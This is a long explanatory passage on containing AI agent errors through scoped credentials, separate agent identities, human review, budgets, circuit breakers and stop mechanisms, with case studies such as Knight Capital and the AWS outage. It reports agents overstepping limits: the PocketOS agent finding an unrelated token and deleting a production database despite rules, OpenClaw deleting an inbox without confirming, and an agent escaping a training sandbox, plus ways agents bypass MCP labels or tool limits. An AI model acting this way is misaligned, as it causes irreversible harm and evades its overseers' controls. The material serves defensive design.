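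Crane complained that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed. Crane was wrong about environments, because Railway does offer tokens limited by environment. But he was right that customers could not limit a token by operation, which is the limit his domain token needed.

The fourth kind of credential, the OAuth token, comes closer to providing one. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person grant an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* describes how the user picks the projects to share, and the application gets the same access as a person with a given role. A viewer can only read, so a viewer's token would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have changed domains either. The role above viewer cannot delete services or whole projects,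 according to Railway's *Project Members*, which does not mention volumes.

Some other providers let customers set separate limits on what actions a credential allows and which resources it covers. Appwrite, which also hosts applications, has separate permissions for reading and changing domains, and every grant specifies the projects or organisations it covers. With a token that could only change domains, the agent could have broken PocketOS's web addresses, but a request to delete its database would have failed.

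### Narrowing what an agent can reach

AWS suggests designing an agent's permissions around the worst damage it could do with them, as well as around its intended job. For example, an agent that analyses storage costs might misclassify important data as unused and delete it to save money. The analysis requires only read access, so the company can withhold permission to delete without hindering the agent's work.

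Companies that write their own agents can go further and change the permissions from step to step. The harness asks AWS for a temporary credential under a role and attaches a session policy, a list that restricts what this one credential may do. The security team can also attach a permission boundary to the role, which sets a ceiling on what the role can grant. An operation succeeds only if all three allow it:

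effective permissions = role ∩ session policy ∩ permission boundary

Suppose the role allows both reading and deleting files. While the agent investigates a fault, the harness attaches a read-only policy, so any attempt to delete a file fails despite the role. If the repair requires deleting a file, the harness can request another credential that covers a single folder. Someone using a ready-made assistant such as Claude Code cannot add these steps to its code and has to choose a narrow role before the session begins.

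Making credentials temporary also limits the harm from forgotten ones. The agent at PocketOS used a long-lived token that Crane had left on disk. If that token had expired an hour after he created it, as Railway's OAuth access tokens do, the request would almost certainly have failed. Expiry helps little when an agent holds a valid credential for its current task, because a deletion takes far less than an hour.

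Where a company keeps its credentials matters as much as how it scopes them. A coding agent with a command line can often read every file that its operator can, so it could do damage with any credential on the operator's machine, even one that nobody meant it to use. Restricting one token achieves little if an account-wide token is stored in the next folder. The PocketOS agent went looking for a credential, much as an agent in Anthropic's internal log had done after an authentication error. Companies therefore need to keep production credentials where an agent working on staging cannot open them.

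Separate credentials would also have helped Alexey Grigorev, whose agent deleted his course platform while setting up a website for another project. If the agent's credential had covered only the new website, AWS would have blocked the deletion of the course database, whatever the state file listed.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and no token remains on disk. The server offers only a predefined set of tools, but an agent that finds a usable token could still bypass those limits by sending a request straight to the API. By Abdelwahab's own account, the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's existing protections this way, so his claim that the predefined tools prevent an agent from going rogue is too strong.

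### Giving the agent its own identity

When an agent uses its operator's credential, the server cannot distinguish the agent from the operator. The company therefore cannot set stricter rules for the agent than for the operator, and after an incident the log may not show which of them acted.

Many agents still connect with their users' credentials. AWS says its own MCP server uses the user's credentials and needs the same permissions the user would need to act directly. However, AWS now labels every request that comes through the MCP servers it manages, and companies can write permission rules that check for the label. For example, a rule that refuses all labeled deletions could stop an agent from deleting a database through these servers while still letting an engineer with the same role delete it by hand.

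AWS adds the label itself, so an agent cannot remove or fake it. But an agent with a command line can bypass the MCP server and contact AWS directly, and its request then has no label and looks like the engineer's. AWS therefore also recommends creating separate roles for agents, with narrower permissions than the equivalent human roles. A separate role still limits an agent that contacts AWS directly, as long as the agent cannot get the engineer's credentials.

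There is no settled standard yet for agent credentials and permissions. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to work out how systems could tell agents from people, and how to link each agent to the user it acts for so that somebody remains accountable. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), which suggests that many organisations have run into the problem.

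### A second person's review

Some jobs require dangerous permissions. An agent that replaces old databases has to be able to delete them, and neither a narrowly scoped token nor a separate identity will stop it from deleting the wrong one. A company can instead require a second person to approve access to production for anyone, human or agent.

AWS made such peer review mandatory after the Cost Explorer outage. The measure fits both explanations of the outage, because a colleague might catch a mistake by either an engineer or an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not".

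The server has to enforce the review, for instance by withholding the credential until the colleague approves. If the only safeguard is a policy that engineers should ask first, an agent with a working credential can act without asking. Crane similarly wants Railway to require confirmation for destructive operations in a form that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a request sent to a person's phone. A prompt to type "DELETE" would be a weak safeguard because an agent can type it too.

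Restricting an agent's permissions does not stop people from carrying out the agent's bad advice. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon attributed one of its retail website's outages in March 2026 to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In that case, the error reached the website through the engineer's permissions.

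### Why broad permissions persist

Security teams recommended least privilege long before there were AI agents, and many companies still don't practise it, partly because broad access takes less work to set up. Railway's sign-in guide for agents recommends the narrowest token that does the job. For an agent working in a user's terminal, though, it recommends Railway's command-line tool as the shortest path. That tool's source code shows that it requests administrator access to workspaces and projects by default. The user's own role still limits the access the tool receives, but on a small team that user is often an administrator.

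People use broadly scoped tokens when narrower ones can't do what they need. The customer who reported that project tokens can delete volumes was complaining that the same tokens cannot rename them. A request to rename a volume does not specify an environment, so Railway cannot check it against the token's scope and refuses it. The only workaround is to use a workspace or account token, which gives a pipeline that needs to rename one volume access to everything in the workspace.

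Agents also accumulate permissions over time. AWS notes that developers add permissions as an agent gains new tools but often fail to remove those it no longer needs, so an agent that began with read-only access can end up able to write and delete across several services. This may be partly because overly broad permissions are harder to notice than overly narrow ones. A permission that is too narrow makes a task fail, so someone soon fixes it, but one that is too broad causes no failure, and a company may discover the excess, as Crane did, only when an agent uses it.

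A company can grant a script permission for exactly the operations it performs, but an agent chooses its operations while it works, so its permissions are harder to limit in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and they leave the question open.

In the example of the online shop with the full disk, the agent could be sure of fixing the deployment by itself only if it had permission to delete folders, move them and enlarge the disk. Those permissions would also let it delete the accounts department's invoices. With read-only access, it could find and report the full folder, but the engineer would have to make the repair. A compromise is to start with read-only access and grant permission for one specific repair after the diagnosis. That keeps the blast radius small, but the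 agent has to wait for someone or something to approve the extra access.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

When narrow permissions are unavailable or inconvenient, people often rely on instructions to the agent instead. In August 2026 a Railway customer asked for a read-only token so that an agent could inspect production without being able to change it (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The accepted answer was that Railway has no such token. It suggested telling the agent to ask before changing production settings or doing anything destructive.

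An instruction like this becomes part of the prompt, where it changes how likely the model is to make particular tool calls. The instruction never reaches Railway's server, so if the model requests a deletion anyway, the server accepts the valid token and deletes the volume. A permission check runs outside the model, after the model has chosen a tool call, so the result doesn't depend on how the model interpreted its instructions.

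Crane writes that Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules both told the agent not to do this sort of thing, and he concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The rule the agent quoted afterwards was narrower than he implies. It prohibited destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them, and deleting a volume at a cloud provider is not a git command. Whoever writes an instruction has to anticipate the dangerous action or trust the model to generalise from a similar one, whereas a credential without permission to delete volumes blocks the deletion whatever command the agent tries.

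Instructions are still worth writing. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, agents overstepped far less often when the prompt stated what the user consented to. Instructions can also express distinctions that permissions cannot. A server can allow or refuse deletions in the shop's "exports-old" folder, but it cannot limit them to files that the accounts department has finished with, because someone has to judge which files those are. If the company leaves that judgement to the agent, it should assume that the agent will sometimes delete the wrong file, and give it access only to folders whose loss the company could bear.

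## How speed turns an error into a large loss, and how limits contain it

An agent's permissions limit how much damage it can do. Within that limit, the damage depends largely on how fast the agent works and how long it continues after its first mistake. Suppose an agent that can edit 100,000 customer records starts writing wrong values into them one by one. The repair is small if someone stops the agent after a minute, but if nobody notices until the next morning, the whole database may need repair.

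### A simple model of the loss

For errors that repeat, a rough estimate is

expected loss = actions per minute × share that are wrong × damage per wrong action × exposure window.

The exposure window is the time, in minutes, from the agent's first wrong action until it has actually stopped. The blast radius, meaning the total value of everything the agent can reach, caps the loss.

Suppose an agent is correcting addresses at 60 writes a minute, 1% of its writes are wrong, and stopping it takes 30 minutes. It makes 1,800 writes in that time, 18 of them wrong. A person with the same error rate who makes one write a minute gets 0.3 wrong on average in the same 30 minutes. If each wrong address costs $20 to find and fix, the agent's errors cost $360 and the person's $6. Both would make the same number of errors over the whole job, but the agent makes 60 times as many before anyone can stop it.

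This assumes that the errors are scattered. If the agent misunderstands the job, for instance by writing delivery addresses into the billing field, all 1,800 writes are wrong and the repair costs $36,000. Misunderstanding one job in a hundred costs the same on average as getting one write in a hundred wrong, about $360 per job. But scattered errors spread that loss across all the jobs, while a misunderstanding concentrates it in one, so a company that has run only a few dozen jobs may well never have seen a $36,000 loss.

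A cap on writes helps most with the expensive kind of error, which makes every record wrong. If the agent must pause after every 50 writes until someone has checked a few of them, the reviewer will see such an error in the first record, and the worst case falls from 1,800 wrong records to 50, or $1,000. Scattered errors are harder to catch this way. At a 1% error rate, about 61% of batches contain no wrong records (0.99^50), and most of the others contain only one, which a reviewer who checks a few records will usually miss. The cap also slows the agent. It fills a batch in 50 seconds, so if each check takes five minutes, its pace drops from 60 writes a minute to fewer than nine.

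### Noticing, deciding and stopping

The exposure window is the time it takes to notice the problem, decide to intervene and stop the agent. If these steps take 20, 8 and 2 of the 30 minutes in the example, an instant stop button would prevent only 120 of the 1,800 wrong writes. An alert that reached someone after one minute instead of 20 would prevent 1,140.

In other cases, stopping the agent takes longer than noticing the problem or deciding to intervene. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She noticed and decided to intervene sooner than most people would have, but she wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on (Fortune, 2026). The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta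 AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary.

Even a leading AI company can be slow to stop an agent. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, September 2026) describes an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox. At the example's pace of one action per second, an agent could take 9,000 actions in that time.

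Monitoring also depends on errors producing visible signs. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first sign usually appeared well after the decisive error, so even a perfectly attentive observer would have responded late.

### When one action does all the damage

The model suits a burst of small errors but applies poorly to PocketOS, where a single request deleted the production volume. A limit of one deletion a day would have allowed that request, and the volume was already gone when the exposure window opened. The only useful protections against such an action are a check before it runs or a delay before it takes effect.

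A limit on an agent's actions is more reliable if it counts the records or resources changed, and if the system that makes the changes enforces it. A limit that counts tool calls can miss a large loss because one call can make many changes. When Alexey Grigorev's agent ran "terraform destroy", the harness handled one tool call, but Terraform turned it into a series of deletion requests to AWS. A cap on tool calls would have counted this as one action, but a cap on deletions in the AWS account might have interrupted the series, though possibly after the database was deleted. Similarly, a single database command can change every row in a table, and an agent can write a short script that makes thousands of changes at the speed of ordinary software.

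### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of automation repeating an error at speed predates language models. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

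Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

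In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

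The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute of trading.

The first signs came before the loss. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

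When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool did not display limits or send alerts, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. If the final positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second.

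People noticed a problem early, but Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A failed repair can thus increase the rate of wrong actions while the system is still running. If the engineers had disconnected the router first, they could have made the same mistake without adding to the losses.

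### Limits before a trade

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*). It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to have automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market.

To limit total exposure, the rule requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. To catch errors, the broker must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of bounds. The price and size checks apply to individual orders and to orders over a short period, so the rule covers a burst of small orders as well as a single huge one.

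Knight had checks for erroneous orders, but most of them came before the router, and the router was creating the bad orders. The SEC found that Knight needed controls at the last point before orders left for the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The equivalent for an agent is a limit enforced by the database or cloud service, which still applies when the model or the harness makes an error.

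The rule also requires regular reviews and an annual certification by the chief executive. In its guide *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, says brokers are expected to test the controls periodically as the basis for that certification. In its reviews, Knight had confirmed that its existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

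### Where the comparison with agents fails

Every share order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can add up its exposure in dollars and compare it with its capital. Deleted files, emails to customers and changed permissions have no common unit, so a company has to estimate the damage from each kind of action and set a separate limit for it.

A broker's orders also go out through a few known connections, whereas an agent with a command line may have many ways to reach the same system. Knight's router could not look for a way around a limit, but an agent may try another route when one is blocked, as the PocketOS agent did when its credential failed.

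The router's error was also unusually regular. It filled the same orders again and again, so comparing orders in with orders out would have exposed it. An agent can make a different plausible mistake on each record without producing anything that looks like a duplicate. Its mistakes can also be harder to reverse. Knight could sell the shares it had wrongly bought, at a terrible price, but a company may have no way to recover deleted data.

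Unless an agent starts a script, people usually have more time to intervene than they did with Knight's router, which made well over 60,000 trades in 45 seconds, the length of a typical Claude Code turn. An agent may also recognise its own mistake and stop, which the router could not do. The most transferable lesson is probably the narrow one from the $2 million limit, that when a limit appears only in a document or on a screen, the speed of the response depends on whoever happens to be watching.

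### What each limit measures

Companies can put four main kinds of limit on an agent, and each acts on a different part of the loss model.

| Control | What it measures | Effect on the loss | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions per minute or hour | Fewer wrong actions before people react | Slow errors and single large actions |
| Budget | Total calls, deletions or spending | A ceiling on the number or cost of actions | Harm below the ceiling |
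| Circuit breaker | A sign of trouble, such as repeated failures | Less time to notice and decide | Errors that look like success |
| Stop switch | Nothing, since a person triggers it | Less time to stop | Everything that happens before the person acts |

A rate limit only gives people more time to notice an error. An agent slowed from 60 writes a minute to six will still make 1,800 wrong writes if nobody checks for five hours. A budget that caps the total number of writes limits the damage even if nobody checks, because the agent has to stop when it reaches the cap.

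*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case at a financial company, second-hand from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An agent reconciling accounts came across a corrupted record, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions, though no attacker was involved. Calls cost a little over $3 on average, so a $500 budget would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or in roughly half a minute.

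Once spent, the budget has to block further calls, because a bill that arrives later, like Knight's monitoring screen, doesn't stop the losses. A spending limit can also fail to prevent other kinds of damage. Deleting a customer's records may cost a fraction of a cent, so an agent could delete a huge number of records within a $500 budget. A company may therefore want a separate limit on deletions.

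A circuit breaker stops an agent when its actions fit a certain pattern, rather than when they reach a set total. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes several triggers for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. The breaker halts the agent and calls a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, if the permission system repeatedly refuses its requests, or if a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent keeps restarting a program whose real problem is a failing database elsewhere, and each restart makes the outage worse.

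A rate limit would slow the restarts, but a breaker that counts failed repairs would end them after, say, the third. The accounting agent's loop would also have tripped this breaker, but the Grigorev deletion would not have, because Terraform reported success. Podala Narasimha's paper presents a design without measurements, so it gives no evidence of how often such breakers would trip correctly. He also concedes that rules can forbid arguments known to be harmful but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise.

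### Setting the threshold

A threshold has to be high enough for ordinary jobs to finish and low enough for the company to bear the loss if the agent reaches it. If each wrong write costs $20 and the company is willing to lose $1,000, the threshold can be at most 50 writes between checks.

A company can estimate the lowest workable limit from records of normal work. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which is about attacks that make an agent waste resources, estimates budgets from logged runs in which nothing went wrong. It sets a separate budget for each kind of work, such as airline or retail customer service, because a normal number of calls in one may be abnormal in another. It uses one set of tasks to estimate the budgets, a second to choose the settings and a third only for the final test. A company can do something similar by setting a limit from last month's logs and counting how many of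 this month's harmless jobs it would have interrupted.

Sometimes the two bounds conflict. If a routine clean-up deletes 400 files but the company can bear to lose only 50, no threshold will work, so the company has to check the deletions beforehand or make them recoverable.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests keeping separate budgets for tool calls, the amount of text the model processes, time, and the risk of a change that breaks a rule. It treats the acceptable risk as a setting that each deployment must calibrate rather than leave to the model. Tight settings have drawbacks. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), circuit breakers keep systems available but sacrifice the task, while adaptive budgets can lower output quality and need careful tuning.

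A budget must also cover every copy of the agent. If an agent with a limit of 50 deletions starts ten sub-agents, each with its own limit of 50, the real limit is at least 500. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, notes that its own safeguard works only within one running program. For services with many users and copies, it recommends a shared quota service that every copy must draw on. The catalogue contains only overruns, so it cannot show how common they are.

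### Where to put the stop switch

The most obvious way to stop an agent is to send it a message, but this is also the least dependable way, because the model has to read the message and act on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) goes through several places to intervene outside the model, each of which leaves something running. If the provider stops the model, the harness may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the company blocks one tool, the agent may retry or use another. If the company shuts down the server that runs the harness, someone or something can start the harness elsewhere. Cutting the power can destroy the logs that would show what happened. None of these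 interventions recalls messages already sent or cancels orders already placed.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agentic systems, while for harms such as deepfakes they mostly lacked the authority.

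Podala Narasimha's stop switch is a single scripted action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its running copies, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions. He argues that revoking the identity alone is enough if every action has to pass through a gateway that checks that identity. That condition fails if the agent has found somebody else's token, as the PocketOS agent had. He also wants staff to rehearse using the switch, which seems sensible given what Knight's engineers did under pressure.

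### Work already under way

An agent's action can still take effect after its framework has reported the run as cancelled, even though people reasonably expect nothing more to happen after a stop. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found this in all six of the widely used agent frameworks it tested, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests replaced the model with small fixed programs so that the results would depend only on the framework.

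In the five frameworks written in Python, this happened when a tool was running on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. Timeouts had similar problems. In some frameworks, an action took effect after a timeout had supposedly ended it, while CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished. The OpenAI kit did better by rejecting time limits on tools it could not interrupt.

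A pause for approval could also fail to stop an agent's other actions. When an agent requested two actions at once and only one required approval, the other went ahead during the pause in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action. This is harmless if the second action is a search, but not if it is a payment that the person was about to forbid.

Khan's tests show that these failures are possible, but not that they are frequent. He found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly from the LangGraph projects. The models he observed on more natural tasks usually made changes one at a time. But newer versions have not removed the problem. In November *Airlock* (2026) listed the OpenAI kit as still unable to stop certain running tools. It also quoted the rules of the Model Context Protocol, under which a service that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the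 work".

The tool can solve part of this by checking for a cancellation as it runs. *Nexus* (2026) ran jobs of twelve short stages and cancelled them after the third. Jobs that checked before each stage stopped there, while jobs that did not check completed all twelve, including eight or nine stages after the system had responded to the cancellation. Checking works only between stages, so a tool that does everything in one long stage will finish it even if the job is cancelled partway through.

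Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate rejects requests from a cancelled run, whatever state the framework has recorded for that run. It blocked all the violations he had measured, provided no action could bypass it. It cannot take back an action that has already passed through.

### Retries and sub-agents

Software that calls unreliable services usually retries failed requests, and a retry can undo a stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a stop can race with running tools, retries, approval requests and helper agents. Its design checks for a stop before every tool call and model request, and withdraws any open approval request so that clicking "approve" ten minutes later doesn't restart the work. In one corner case it records, a stop arrives while the harness is waiting to retry, and the harness treats the stop as an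 ordinary failure.

Limits can also cause retries. If a service rejects a call because the agent has reached its rate limit, the agent may call again or look for another way to do the same thing. A harness can reduce this by showing the model why the call failed and when, if ever, it may try again.

Resuming a paused agent can repeat actions it has already taken. In both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested, the interrupted step restarted from the beginning, so an action that came before the pause happened twice. A customer could receive two refunds if somebody paused the agent after the first and then approved its next action. Three other frameworks avoided this by saving the results of completed work.

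A stop must also reach every sub-agent. *Airlock* reports that in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue after a cancellation. If a main agent has asked five others to each clean up a database, stopping only the main agent leaves all five clean-ups in progress with nothing to coordinate them.

### Stopping halfway

Even when a stop works perfectly, it can leave a system worse off than if the task had finished or never started. Suppose the online shop's agent is moving the "exports-old" folder to cheaper storage and deletes each file as soon as it has copied it. If someone stops it halfway, the accounts department's invoices are split between two places, and a program that looks in one place will find only half of them.

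Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where suddenly cutting the power can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, and machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop. An agent that is deleting the wrong records should be stopped immediately, but one that is halfway through a correct transfer between two accounts should finish the transfer first. The person who presses the switch may not know which case applies, so it helps to decide in advance where each job can safely stop.

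Operators can also contain an agent without shutting it down. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, notes that a sequence of actions can cause harm even when the rules permit each one, and proposes options such as pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions or deferring an action until some condition holds. For example, limiting an agent that is behaving suspiciously to read-only access lets it keep investigating without changing anything.

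Giving an agent new instructions partway through a task is risky. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew part of the request. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with what the user now wanted. After a serious error, it may therefore be safer to end the session and start a new one with a description of the system's current state.

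The order of the steps can make a halt less harmful. If the shop's agent copies the whole folder and compares the copy with the original before deleting anything, a stop before the deletion leaves every invoice where the accounts department expects it. The disk stays full for longer, and the deletion is one large action, but a person or a program can check it before it runs.

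## How errors spread through connected systems and other agents

Stopping an agent does not stop the systems that have already reacted to what it did. Other programs may have copied its wrong data or still be resending failed requests, and automatic repair tools may be responding to the symptoms. The damage can then grow in systems the agent had no permission to touch.

Suppose the online shop keeps its stock figures in one service that runs on ten servers. Each server can answer 150 requests a second, so together they can answer 1,500, and customers normally send about 1,000. The service becomes slow, and an agent responsible for keeping it fast restarts all ten servers at once, which takes the service down for 20 seconds.

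### What one restart sets off

The restart breaks the connection of every program that uses the service, including the website, the phone app and the scanners in the warehouse. They all try to reconnect as soon as the service is back. If each program repeats a failed request up to three times, 1,000 requests a second can become 4,000, far more than the servers can handle. By the time a server reaches a request in the queue, the program that sent it may have timed out and sent another. The servers then spend their time answering expired requests, and the service can stay overloaded long after the original problem has gone.

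The shop also runs automated controllers, programs that monitor a measurement and act when it leaves its normal range. One of them removes any server that responds too slowly. If it removes four of the ten, the other six can answer only 900 requests a second, fewer than customers generate even without repeats. Those six then slow down, and the controller starts removing them too. Another controller detects that web pages are loading slowly and adds web servers, which open more connections to the stock service. The agent finds the service slow again and restarts it.

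Meanwhile, the website spreads bad data by recording a zero whenever it cannot get a stock figure. The purchasing program and the customer-service agent cannot distinguish this from a real zero, so the program orders 500 more of an item that already fills the warehouse, and the agent emails buyers that their orders are cancelled. The overload may clear within minutes once engineers intervene, but that won't undo the purchase orders or emails.

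The agent's credential covered one service. An estimate of its blast radius based only on its permissions would have missed most of this damage.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A chain of this kind disrupted AWS for about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes only conventional automation, with no language model.

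DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and AWS updates those addresses automatically. A component called the Planner writes successive plans of which addresses to use. Three Enactors apply the plans, working independently so that one can fail without harm. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place.

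That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because it relied on an earlier check that was no longer valid. The second Enactor had meanwhile begun its routine clean-up of very old plans, and it deleted the one now in use. DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region no longer resolved to any server, and no Enactor could repair it.

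Each component followed its own sensible rule, but the rules together had a defect that appeared only when the steps happened in an unlucky order. Engineers call this a race condition. Alexey Grigorev's agent made a comparable mistake when it relied on a Terraform state file that had listed only duplicates earlier in the evening.

Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but most of the outage came afterwards. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a "lease" on each physical machine and has to renew it through a process that needs DynamoDB. Many leases had expired, and when DynamoDB returned, EC2's management system tried to re-establish them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and every timeout queued another. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before limiting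 the incoming work and restarting selected parts of the management system, which cleared the queues. A restart can therefore be the right choice, but these engineers also limited incoming work, which the agent at the shop had not done.

Automated controllers then made the problem worse. EC2 was starting new servers before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks on working equipment alternately failed and passed. Each change led the automation to remove capacity or put it back. This overloaded the health-checking system and triggered a wider automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. The connection errors ended only after engineers turned off automatic failover.

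Bad data played a smaller part. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, and its designers had built it to bypass the account system if that system failed. But the account system returned invalid answers instead of failing outright. The support site accepted them, and legitimate customers could not get in.

### What agents add to a cascade

AWS could reconstruct the race condition because its components follow fixed rules, and engineers can test the same sequence again after correcting the faulty rule. An agent may restart a slow service one day and add servers the next, so engineers who have tested their controllers against a restart know little about how those controllers would respond to the agent's other repairs.

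By reading an ordinary program's code, engineers can list most of the services it calls, but an agent chooses its connections while it works. The PocketOS agent reached a production database through a token unrelated to its task, so a diagram of the staging environment would not have shown that connection.

Several agents running on the same model may also make the same choice at the same moment, as the shop's clients do when they reconnect. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between two resources. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose one resource and at least two chose the other. In one condition, each agent in a group received a different arbitrary number. Total demand for each resource hardly changed, but choices within groups became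 more mixed, and nine of 24 groups finished all their jobs. Engineers similarly make each ordinary client wait a random time before reconnecting.

Unlike a fixed controller, an agent may notice that two restarts have not helped and look for another cause. When several agents share the work, though, the agent has to treat doing so as its job.

### Teams in which no agent owns the result

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Catching 27 of them, the minimum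 needed to reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders, which could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot use tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

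The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview, all three behaviours were less common in teams. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only about 4 points higher after the analysis controlled for these behaviours. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers did not vary the behaviours directly. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

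When a coding agent ignores a fault in somebody else's module, it lets harm through by staying within its assignment. Developers want that restraint in other settings, and Qu and colleagues counted it as a failure when an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Training agents to take more initiative could prevent some of this harm but also lead them to exceed their authorisation more often.

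Giving one agent explicit authority worked best. The manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file, and also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Together, these two measures brought teams on the sepsis task back to the level of single agents and closed most of the gap on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In another test, on consulting proposals with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised teams above the single agent's score.

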